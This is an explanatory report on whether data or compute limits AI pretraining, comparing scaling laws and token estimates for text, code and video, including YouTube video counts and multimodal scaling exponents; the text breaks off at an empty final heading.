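# Whether data or compute limits learning from video, compared with text and code

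## How to tell whether data or compute is the limit

An AI model learns most of what it can do from raw records of human activity, such as web pages, computer code, photographs and film. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a very large quantity of this material through the model, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the material well. Pretraining requires both data and computing power, or compute, and either can run short first. A laboratory with idle chips and no new text is limited by data, while one with more video than its chips can process is limited by compute.

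Forecasters of AI progress need to know whether data or compute will limit developers. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, point out that developers have so far faced no major limit beyond the supply of chips. If chips remain the only bottleneck, forecasters can predict capabilities by extrapolating chip production and spending. If data runs out first, those predictions will be too high, because the extra chips will have too little new data to process. The limit may also differ between text, code and video, and a shortage of one would matter less if models could learn some of the same things from another that was plentiful.

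### Learning by prediction

Before training starts, a tokenizer cuts the data into tokens, the units that the model processes. Text tokens are mostly pieces of words, and in English a token averages about 0.8 words. A video token represents a small patch of a frame, or the same patch across several frames. The model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine what it predicts from a given input. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size.

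Suppose a training text contains the words "the kettle began to boil". Given "the kettle began to", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. If that token is "boil", the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.3 for 10%, and zero for 100%. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

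Video works in much the same way. Given a ten-second clip of someone pouring tea, the program can hide a patch around the spout and have the model fill it in from the rest of the picture, or it can show the first five seconds and have the model predict a later frame. Depending on the design, the loss is again based on probabilities or on the distance between the predicted patch and the real one. This is unsupervised learning (many researchers say self-supervised), in which the answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label the clip "tea". Labeling takes hours of human work, but the next word or frame is already in the recording, which is why the quantity of raw material matters so much.

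### From data to compute

The compute of a training run, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it with a formula that the field still uses:

C ≈ 6ND

Here D is the number of tokens the model processes, and 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more because, as the technical report *CWM* (2025) explains, the program must calculate the effect of both the parameters and the inputs they acted on.

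The formula leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and the cost of attention grows with the length of the passage. On the operation counts of Kaplan and colleagues, attention costs as much as everything else together once the passage is twelve times as long, in tokens, as the model is wide. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, that is about 98,000 tokens. Pretraining on text mostly stays well below this. A long video clip need not, and there 6ND would be too low. (In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token uses only part of the parameters, N counts only the part in use.)

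The formula gives the cost of a run, but not how to divide a budget. The same C buys a large model that sees few tokens or a small model that sees many. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the split with the lowest loss. They described the results with a scaling law, a fitted formula for the loss:

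L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs. With a fixed compute budget, a larger N means a smaller D, so one penalty falls as the other rises. The compute-optimal split is the one that minimizes their sum.

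Hoffmann's team located that point by three methods and found each time that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. *Gopher*, an earlier model from the same laboratory, DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. To test their finding, the team used the same compute to train *Chinchilla*, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became known as the Chinchilla rule of thumb.

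The two results combine into one. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and putting that into the cost formula gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

This is the compute at which a compute-optimal run uses all D tokens. It grows with the square of D, so ten times as much data requires a hundred times as much compute.

| Tokens (D) | Parameters (N = D/20) | Compute (C = 0.3D²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 5 billion | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
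| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10 trillion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Hoffmann and colleagues published projections consistent with this, pairing 20.2 billion tokens with 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 205.1 billion tokens with 1.23 × 10²² FLOP.

The rule that compute should grow as the square of the data depends on an exponent that researchers have revised before. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the optimal amount of data grows only as compute to the power 0.27. On that law, ten times the data would call for about 5,000 times the compute, and hardly anyone would ever run out of text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model and is normally reduced over the course of a run. The earlier team had used the same schedule for runs of every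 length, which made short runs look worse than they were. The 2022 estimates of the exponent lie between 0.50 and 0.54, so ten times the data needs roughly 70 to 100 times the compute. Much of the worry that data might run short therefore comes from this correction to the fitted curve.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the squared relationship between compute and data, but less depends on it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports optimal ratios of around 10 to 12 on two other collections of web text. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained 988 models with tokens of different lengths and found that the stable quantity is bytes of text per parameter, about 60 in the experiments they show in most detail. With a common tokenizer that averages 4.57 bytes per token, 60 bytes is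 about 13 tokens; with longer tokens it would be fewer. Halving the ratio from 20 to 10 changes 0.3D² to 0.6D² and reduces the data needed for a given compute budget by a factor of 1.4. That difference is tolerable when the stocks and budgets in question differ by factors of ten or a hundred. But a rule fitted to text tokens may not hold for video tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code and again found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They expected a similar trade-off for other kinds of data but did not test it, so checking it for image and video models requires scaling laws fitted to those models.

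### The test

Solving the formula for D gives the compute-optimal amount of data for a compute budget C, D = √(C/0.3). Villalobos and colleagues use the same expression to project the demand for text. The test is to compare this amount, calculated for the largest run a developer can afford, with the usable stock, meaning the data of a given kind that the developer can obtain and that is worth training on. Training on that kind of data is data-limited if the stock is smaller than the compute-optimal amount, and compute-limited if it is larger.

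A compute-optimal run would use up a stock of 1 trillion tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with a model of 50 billion parameters. A university group with 10²² FLOP should train on about 180 billion tokens. It is compute-limited, because it would leave more than four fifths of the stock unused and more data of the same quality would help it little. The largest known training run, according to the research institute Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Newer runs may well be larger, since the institute estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.) A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens, so a developer with that much compute and only 1 trillion tokens would be severely data-limited.

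Whether there is enough video depends on the compute budget, and the answer changes over time. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web data and 300% a year, a quadrupling, for the compute spent on pretraining. By the square-root rule, four times the compute calls for twice the data. If the university group's compute budget quadrupled each year while its stock of video grew by 3%, the group would go from compute-limited to data-limited in about two and a half years. The date of that change therefore matters to a forecaster at least as much as which limit applies today.

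Loss can keep falling after the crossing, because a larger model still reduces the size penalty even though a fixed D holds the data penalty constant. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a developer with a fixed stock of text could gain the equivalent of up to about two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling by enlarging the model before reaching a plateau. The developer can also train on the same data more than once. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much repeated and paraphrased text helps and found that the benefit levels off at a ceiling. They call training "data-bound" only once it has reached that ceiling and only new data helps. The test here counts training as data-limited earlier, once further compute helps less than it would with fresh data.

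### Where the test misleads

Developers may not be able to use all the data that exists. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use private messages at scale, for legal reasons and because competing companies each hold a part of them. Overestimating the usable data leads to a larger error in the compute estimate, because the compute that a stock supports grows with the square of the number of tokens. A developer who can get only a tenth of the trillion tokens runs out of data at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute that the full stock would support.

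The 20-token rule ignores the cost of running a model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run, and many developers train far past the optimal ratio for that reason. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 257 models and reports a median of 1,040 training tokens per parameter for ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. At that ratio, a model of about 1 billion parameters uses up the toy stock with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute-optimal figure. For developers who train this way, the test overestimates how much compute they can use before data runs short.

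The test also treats lower loss as the goal, but people want models to be skilled. For text, lower loss goes with greater skill fairly well. Qin and colleagues plotted benchmark results against loss for models of up to 600 million parameters, and runs on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text all fell on a single curve. *Chinchilla*, which had lower loss than *Gopher*, beat it on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The best use of a budget may also depend on the skill. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that memorization improves with more parameters per token and reasoning with more tokens per parameter.

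Lower prediction error is a weaker sign of better question answering for video than for text or code, because much of a frame is detail that nobody will ask about. A video model could cut its error a good deal by predicting foliage, running water and camera noise more accurately, yet answer questions about the scene no better than before.

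## How much text, code and video there is, counted in tokens

To apply the test, a forecaster needs to know the stock, which is all the data of one kind that exists, regardless of access or quality. Estimates for text run from about 130 trillion tokens to about 3,100 trillion, depending mainly on how much of the web is included. The largest open collection of code has roughly 10 trillion tokens. For video, the count depends on the choice of tokenizer. Researchers know how many hours of video are on YouTube to within a factor of two or three, but the same hours can come to 30 trillion tokens or 100,000 trillion.

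### Text

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, made three estimates of how much human-written text exists, each covering more of the web than the last. They then adjusted the estimates for quality and repetition.

| Stock of text | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 (95%) |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 (95%) |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 (95%) |
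| Effective stock | about 300 | 100–1,000 (90%) |

Most open training sets derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that covers about 75 billion distinct URLs. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, excluding HTML. At about 4 bytes per token, the archive contains roughly 130 trillion tokens.

The indexed web is everything a search engine lists. To estimate its size, the team chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of web documents, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. That was the median estimate across the 100 words, with an interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. At 7,000 bytes a page, this gives about 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which lets all the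 inputs vary, gives a median of 510 trillion. Both figures depend on Google's result counts, which are unreliable. The programming interface the team used reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page does for the same words.

The team estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. Based on posting habits on large platforms, they estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Facebook's 3 billion users, for instance, each write about one post and five comments a month, which the team estimates at 10 trillion tokens a year. They then scaled the 2024 amount to the number of users in every other year and added up the years.

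The team also estimated the closed web directly, by dividing a platform's text by its share of web traffic. This gives 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook and 140 trillion using Reddit. The team expects these figures to be right only to within an order of magnitude. The interval around 3,100 trillion spans less than a factor of three, which looks too narrow given these results.

The effective stock is the size of the indexed web after two adjustments. The first is for quality, because much web text is junk. The authors are 95% confident that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. In one experiment they cite, ordinary filters cut a sample of Common Crawl to a fifth of its size, and the model did best when the researchers then discarded half of what remained. The second adjustment multiplies the stock by up to five to account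 for repeated training on the same text. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives about 300 trillion.

So only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct (50 to 200 trillion if the distinct share is 10% to 40%). The test assumes fresh data, so it should use this smaller number.

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. They attribute the thirtyfold increase in their estimate since then to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages can train a model as well as books and papers do, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Training on the same text more than once does little harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. The web itself hardly grew in that time. They estimate its growth at between 0% and 10% a year, partly because old links die as new pages appear, so the indexed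 web would hold at most about 620 trillion tokens by 2026.

Machine-written text is growing faster. In early 2024, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. The estimates exclude such text, but it is hard to filter out of web pages collected today.

### Code

Most public code sits in repositories, the project folders that programmers share on sites such as GitHub. Programmers often copy whole projects to modify them and paste other people's libraries into their own projects, so counting files greatly overstates how much different code there is.

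The largest open collection of code is The Stack v2, which Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*) built from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. The full collection is 67.5 terabytes, and removing near-duplicates cuts it to 32.1 terabytes. After further filtering, the training set has about 900 billion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues measured an average of 3.78 characters per token on GitHub code with GPT-4's tokenizer. At that rate, the full collection is about 18 trillion tokens, and the version without near-duplicates is about 8.5 trillion. The older GPT-2 tokenizer averages only 2.53 characters per token on code, so the same files would come to about 27 and 13 trillion tokens. It produces more tokens because programmers indent with runs of spaces, and it uses a separate token for nearly every space. For ordinary English, the two tokenizers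 differ by only about 5%.

The Stack v2 leaves out private company repositories, public code whose licenses restrict reuse, and all code written since its source archive was copied in 2023. The total amount of public code may be several times larger than the dataset. Even so, there is probably 10 to 100 times as much clean, distinct text as clean, distinct code.

### Hours of video

A count of video has to start from hours, and YouTube is the obvious place to begin. We can estimate its total hours by multiplying the upload rate by time, or the number of videos by their average length.

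The usual figure for YouTube's upload rate is 500 hours of video a minute, which Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025) attributes to the company. Ten years at that rate would add up to about 2.6 billion hours, but the rate has not been constant. In 2010 it was 24 hours a minute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *By the numbers* (2010).

YouTube publishes no list of its videos, so outside researchers have had to find them by guessing their identifiers. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, made the first large random sample this way. Each video has an 11-character identifier, one of 2⁶⁴ (about 18.4 quintillion) possibilities. If a researcher tries identifiers at random, the share that lead to a video, multiplied by 2⁶⁴, gives an estimate of how many videos there are.

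Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, describes the shortcut that made this practical for his team. It let them test about 32,000 identifiers with each attempt, and roughly one attempt in 50,000 found a video. Dividing the 18.4 quintillion possible identifiers by these rounded numbers gives about 11.5 billion videos. The team's own estimate at the end of 2023 was 13.3 billion, over 4 billion of them posted that year. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, put the total at almost 15 billion.

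YouTube has announced a higher count of 20 billion videos uploaded in all (Tubefilter, 2025). The random samples contain only videos that anyone can watch, so private and deleted ones presumably explain much of the gap. *TubeCensus* (Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco, 2026) assembled a list of over 106 million channels from archived web pages and concluded that these channels had made 30% to 36% of all YouTube videos. It took the total number of videos from the earlier estimates, so its result is not independent evidence for them.

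The average length of a video is less certain. A societas.online summary of the 2023 sample gives a "median" of 615 seconds, but it also gives 82% as the share of videos lasting ten minutes or less, so the median can't be over 600 seconds. The 615 seconds is presumably the mean, which a small number of very long videos pull upward. RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy* gives the median as 64 seconds, which fits the other shares much better. The total depends on the mean, and 15 billion videos averaging 615 seconds make about 2.6 billion hours.

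The two methods agree almost exactly, but partly by luck. YouTube now says people upload over 20 million videos a day. If that came to 500 hours a minute, the average new video would last only about 130 seconds. Uploads would total about 2,400 hours a minute if 20 million videos a day averaged 615 seconds each.

Either new videos are much shorter than old ones, or the figure of 500 hours is out of date, or both. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman found that Hindi videos are much shorter than those in the other languages they studied, and that more than half of the Hindi videos in their sample were from 2023. YouTube no longer lists the figure of 500 hours on its press page. If the higher rate is right, YouTube adds about 1.2 billion hours a year, and the total is considerably more than 2.6 billion hours.

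*TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube has become quicker to block automated queries, and attributes this partly to companies scraping the site for AI training data. The blocking interrupts the sampling that produced the estimates above, so better estimates may be slow to arrive.

Professionally made video is a very small part of the total. Pew Research Center's *Popular YouTube channels produced a vast amount of content* (2019) counted 48,486 hours of new video from popular channels in one week, with an average length of 12 minutes per video. That is about 5 hours a minute, or 1% of the usual upload figure. The rest is much more varied. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that nearly 30% of the randomly sampled videos that researchers watched were about video games.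 Others were slideshows of still photographs or three-second clips with barely any sound. The upload total includes all of this video, whether or not it is worth training on.

There is little data on video outside YouTube. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the total by multiplying the YouTube figure by about 14, because YouTube receives 7% of web traffic and they assume that its share of all video is similar. They also note that the stock could easily grow, since the approximately 7 billion camera sensors made in 2020 would produce over a thousand times as much video as the web now holds if they all recorded continuously for a year.

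### Tokens per second

The number of tokens in a video of a given length depends on the developer's choices. Suppose a developer shrinks every frame to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each frame then has 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. At 24 frames a second, the usual rate for film, one second of video is 6,144 tokens.

Several methods reduce that number. Merging each patch with the same patch in the next three frames gives 1,536 tokens a second. Keeping only one frame a second gives 256, but misses anything quick that happens between frames, such as most of a tennis serve. Larger patches or smaller frames reduce the number further, but blur fine detail such as print.

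Tokens also differ in how much information they can hold. A discrete token is one entry from a fixed list of possible patches, just as a text token is one entry from a fixed vocabulary. If the list has 65,536 entries, each token carries 16 bits, so a frame of 256 tokens takes up 512 bytes, compared with 196,608 bytes for the original pixels. A continuous token is a series of numbers, often hundreds, and can preserve much more of the patch. Two models can therefore process the same number of tokens but receive very different amounts of detail.

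Rates in actual systems vary accordingly. For video that users submit to the Gemini 2 models, Google's developer documentation gives 258 tokens per frame at one frame a second, plus 32 tokens a second for sound. A low-resolution setting cuts the total from 290 tokens a second to about 100. The rate in pretraining may be different.

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes tokenizers for models that generate video. One turns each block of eight frames by 16 by 16 pixels into a single discrete token. At that rate, footage of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 24 frames a second becomes 3,600 tokens for every eight frames, or 10,800 tokens a second. A model that generates a scene needs detail that a model answering questions about it can discard.

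At the other extreme, a developer could keep only the spoken words. Speech at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words an hour, or roughly 12,000 tokens. The table applies four token rates to one hour of footage and to ten years of YouTube uploads at 500 hours a minute.

| Method | Tokens per hour | Tokens in 2.6 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 12,000 | 32 trillion |
| 10 tokens a second | 36,000 | 95 trillion |
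| One frame a second, 256 tokens each | 921,600 | 2,400 trillion |
| Cosmos tokenizer, 1,280 × 720 pixels | 38.9 million | 100,000 trillion |

The transcript figure is an upper limit, since many videos contain no speech. At 10 tokens a second, YouTube holds about as many tokens as the distinct, usable text on the indexed web. At 256 tokens a second, it holds nearly five times as many as the entire indexed web, including low-quality text. The figure in the last row is over 3,000 times the figure in the first, so the choice of tokenizer affects the estimate far more than the uncertainty about how many hours of video there are.

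Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the video on the web amounts to 1,350 trillion tokens, but they count tokens differently, by how much text a second of video is worth to a model. They began with still images. An earlier estimate had found that an image contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text. Image tokenizers often use hundreds of tokens per image, though Villalobos and colleagues suspect that many of these are redundant. They took the geometric mean of 3 and 300, which is about 30, and treated each second of video as one independent image.

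The published total for video is inconsistent with the stated rate of 30 tokens a second. At that rate, ten years of YouTube uploads, about 9.5 trillion seconds, would come to about 280 trillion tokens. The paper's estimate for YouTube is 100 trillion, or roughly 10 tokens a second. Its total of 1,350 trillion for all video implies the same lower rate, with YouTube making up 7% of the total. At 30 tokens a second, all video would come to about 4,000 trillion tokens, more than the paper's estimate for text on the whole web.

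Even 30 tokens a second may be too high. The authors acknowledge that nearly all the useful information in a video might be in the speech, which they put at no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second. They concluded that video would not change their projections much, since it was worth about as much as the text already on the web. That conclusion depends heavily on how much text a second of video is worth for training, which nobody has measured. An experiment could measure it by finding how much less text a model needs when it also trains on video.

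### LeCun's comparison in bytes

In a widely shared post of March 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared the number of bytes a language model and a small child learn from. A large model at the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about a million fibers each, and LeCun assumed that each fiber carries 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 megabytes a second and about 10¹⁵ bytes in four years. By this estimate, the child has taken in some 50 times as much data as the model through the eyes alone. LeCun concluded that AI would never reach human level by learning from text and would have to learn from rich sensory input such as video.

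The factor of 50 depends on LeCun's assumptions. In later talks he used about 1 byte a second for each nerve fiber and a larger body of training text, and the child and the model came out roughly equal, at around 10¹⁴ bytes each. The broader argument mostly holds, because a child still gets as much raw data in four years as a model gets from most of the usable public web, and YouTube receives 16,000 hours of video in about half an hour.

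A more serious objection is that most of those bytes are redundant. A child looking at a kitchen wall for a minute receives over a gigabyte by LeCun's first count, and nearly all of it could be predicted from the first second. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes up about 187 megabytes a second. A typical internet stream reduces that to well under one megabyte a second, mostly by storing what changes from one frame to the next. Text is much less redundant, and an ordinary compression program shrinks English only to perhaps a third or a quarter of its size.

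The child's four years of seeing come to about 15 billion tokens, assuming 16,000 hours at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame. That is nearly 700 times fewer than the 10 trillion tokens used to train the language model in LeCun's comparison, although the child has 50 times more data than the model when both are counted in bytes.

LeCun agreed that visual data is highly redundant but argued that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a model can learn to predict only what is predictable. Pure noise would indeed teach a model nothing, but a model also gains less and less from repeated examples of the same regularity. One that has learned that walls stay where they are gains very little from another hour of footage of a wall, while an hour of someone cooking may teach it a good deal about liquids, heat and hands. The value of footage depends on how much of it is predictable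 in ways the model has not yet learned, which neither bytes nor tokens measure.

Another difficulty is that people blind from birth develop normal intelligence without any visual data. LeCun replied that touch also carries a lot of information. That may be true, but then his argument is for sensory experience in general, and YouTube videos don't record touch.

A token count indicates how much computation is needed to train on the data. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of tokens. A tokenizer that cuts the same film into twice as many pieces therefore doubles the compute needed for one pass through it, but adds no new scenes. *Scaling Law Hypothesis for Multimodal Model* (Sun and Guo, 2024) proposes a formula in which performance rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens from each kind of data, with that number calculated as raw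 size divided by a compression factor. Taken literally, the formula implies that a developer could improve a model by compressing the same footage less. Extra detail probably helps up to a point, but the paper reports no experiments to find that point.

For the test, the stock and the compute-optimal amount of data must therefore be counted in the same tokens. A figure in text equivalents, such as the 1,350 trillion, can be compared with an estimate of web text, but it can't be used in the compute formula for a model that reads 256 tokens per second of video, because that model would process about 25 times as many tokens for the same video.

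## How much data a training budget calls for: text, code, images and video

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives about 41 trillion tokens for the largest known training run, was derived from text. Researchers have since fitted similar rules to images, sound and video. They agree that the compute-optimal amount of data grows as a power of the compute budget, but their estimates of the exponent differ. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.50 to 0.54 for text, while published values for visual data range from 0.31 to 0.64.

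A fit on video gives about 0.59. Extrapolating that fit to the largest known training run gives roughly 450 trillion tokens, eleven times the figure for text. This number is only a rough guide, because the fit used very small models and the extrapolation covers eight orders of magnitude of compute.

### How an IsoFLOP experiment works

Teams usually find the best split between model size and data with an IsoFLOP experiment, in which they train models of different sizes with the same compute. With a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, for example, since C ≈ 6ND, a model with 1 billion parameters can process 167 billion tokens, one with 3 billion can process 56 billion, and one with 10 billion only 17 billion. The team plots each model's final loss against the logarithm of its size. The points form a U because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest have seen too little data. The lowest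 point of a parabola fitted to them gives the best size, which would be about 2.9 billion parameters by the 20-token rule.

The team repeats this for several budgets and plots the best size against compute, both on logarithmic scales. If the points fall on a straight line, the best model size and the best amount of data follow power laws:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

The exponent a is the slope of the line for model size, and b is the slope for data. They add up to 1 because compute is proportional to N times D. At b = 0.50, ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times the data and a model 3.2 times as large. At b = 0.63, it calls for 4.3 times the data and a model 2.3 times as large. A type of data is called data-hungry when b is above 0.5, because the amount needed then grows faster than the model.

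Some teams skip the parabolas and fit the loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to all their runs at once. Minimizing it for a fixed product of N and D gives

b = α/(α + β)

A large β makes b smaller because the penalty for limited data shrinks quickly as data is added. A modest increase in data is therefore enough, and the rest of the compute can go into a larger model.

The exponent describes only how the best amount of data grows with the budget. To get a number of tokens, a forecaster also needs the level, meaning the best amount of data at some known budget. Two kinds of data could both have b = 0.50 while one needs 20 tokens per parameter and the other needs 400.

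*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) made the first broad set of fits outside text and found that loss falls predictably with scale for images, video and pairs of images and text. According to *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the 2020 paper's advice on splitting compute overestimated the benefit of larger models because, like Kaplan and colleagues, it used intermediate points in long runs to stand in for the results of shorter runs. In IsoFLOP experiments on small images, Yan and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly with compute than the 2020 paper had estimated.

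### Images and text in one model

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, report the widest gap between vision and language. The team, from Meta and New York University, trained models from scratch on text and visual data together. The models learned text by predicting the next token, and images by diffusion, which means predicting how to remove random noise mixed into an image's tokens. They measured the loss separately on held-out web text and on captioned still images.

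In dense models, where every token uses all the parameters, b was 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. In mixture-of-experts models with 16 times as many experts as any one token uses, b was 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. The gap was half as large in these models, mainly because language needed more data.

Tong and colleagues illustrate the dense result with very large models. Data grows with model size as N^(b/a), which is N^1.13 for language and N^1.70 for vision. The ratio of vision's data needs to language's therefore grows as about N^0.57. This ratio is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. With the mixture-of-experts exponents, the same calculation gives about 10 times at 1 trillion active parameters.

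These multiples are large because they are calculated at a fixed model size, and a trillion-parameter model that processes far more visual tokens also uses far more compute. At equal compute, the difference is much smaller. Going from 10²¹ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP multiplies compute by 500,000, so a gap of 0.10 in b means 500,000^0.10, or about 3.7, times as much data.

The gap at equal model size still matters to a developer who wants one model for both text and images. A model of the right size for its text will be trained on too few images. If the developer adds enough images, the model will be too small for the compute used to train it. Developers may not mind this much, since many already train language models on far more data than is compute-optimal for their size.

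*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) found no gap between text and vision. The team ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, on up to 150 billion tokens of text, images and sound. They fitted the loss formula with extra terms for repeated data and for interference between the kinds of data.

For text, α and β were both 0.34. For images, they were 0.50 and 0.51, so loss fell faster than it did for text as either the model or the data grew. Because α and β were about equal in both cases, b was 0.50 for both text and images. For audio, α was 0.32 and β was 0.52, which gives b = 0.38. Extra compute for audio should therefore go mostly into a larger model, which could matter for video with a soundtrack.

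The two teams trained their models on different tasks. Khandelwal and colleagues turned each image into discrete tokens, which their models predicted one at a time, like words. Their vision loss also includes the loss on the captions. The runs on images alone used 5 to 25 billion tokens, a narrow range for estimating how loss changes with data.

Two other studies are less relevant to learning to see, because their models never had to predict any part of an image. Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained models that take in images but produce only text. Khandelwal and colleagues list the resulting b as 0.47. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on text and on documents with images, but calculated the loss only on the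 text.

Wu and colleagues found that b for the multimodal data rose from 0.314 to 0.378 as they increased that data from a tenth to three tenths of the amount of text. Both values are low, but they describe how much illustrated text a model needs to get better at predicting the words. Most raw video has no accompanying words apart from speech, so these exponents are a poor guide to how much footage a model needs.

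All four studies tested vision on still images. Video is redundant, which probably lowers the value of each token, but it also shows motion, which a model can't learn from a single photograph. A fit on photographs can't show which of these two effects is larger.

### What happens when every pixel is a token

Yan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divided images as finely as possible, with one token per pixel. They shrank photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, making each a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and trained models to predict the next pixel. They trained seven model shapes at each of five compute budgets, up to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and repeated the experiment at two other resolutions.

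At 32 by 32 pixels, images called for over 400 tokens per parameter, 10 to 20 times the ratio for text, even though b was 0.45, slightly below the value for text. Yan and colleagues attribute the higher ratio to how little a single pixel means. The word "cat" implies fur, whiskers and meowing, while a gray pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky.

Here the ratio of tokens to parameters matters more than the exponent. At a fixed budget, the best amount of data grows with the square root of that ratio, so a ratio 20 times as high calls for about 4.5 times as much data. Even over the whole range from 10²¹ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lower exponent reduces the growth in data by a factor of only 1.9, which offsets less than half of that increase.

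The best split also depended on the task. The exponent b was 0.44 for classifying images by their content and 0.51 for completing a picture from its top half. In the paper's projections, generation needs about 2.5 to 4 times as many images as classification at the same budget. The abstract claims that the data for generation must grow three to five times faster, but the exponents are much closer than that. A developer who wanted to generate pictures and chose the split by loss alone would have used too little data.

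To check the fits, the team trained two models with five times the compute of the largest earlier runs. They had predicted 46.39% accuracy in classification and got 46.41%. The prediction for picture completion was similarly close. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the fits would hold for budgets thousands of times larger.

The exponent b falls as resolution rises. The team's projections for classification imply a b of about 0.54 at 16 by 16 pixels and about 0.35 at 64 by 64. For picture completion, b falls from about 0.55 to 0.43. A larger picture contains more tokens, but it also contains everything in the smaller version, so the developer needs fewer additional pictures and more parameters to model the detail.

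If video behaves the same way, a finer tokenizer would put more tokens in each hour of footage, and the number of hours needed would grow more slowly. A value of b measured with one tokenizer could then be quite wrong for another, even with the same footage. Yan and colleagues tested no images larger than 64 by 64 pixels and no video.

### Fits on video itself

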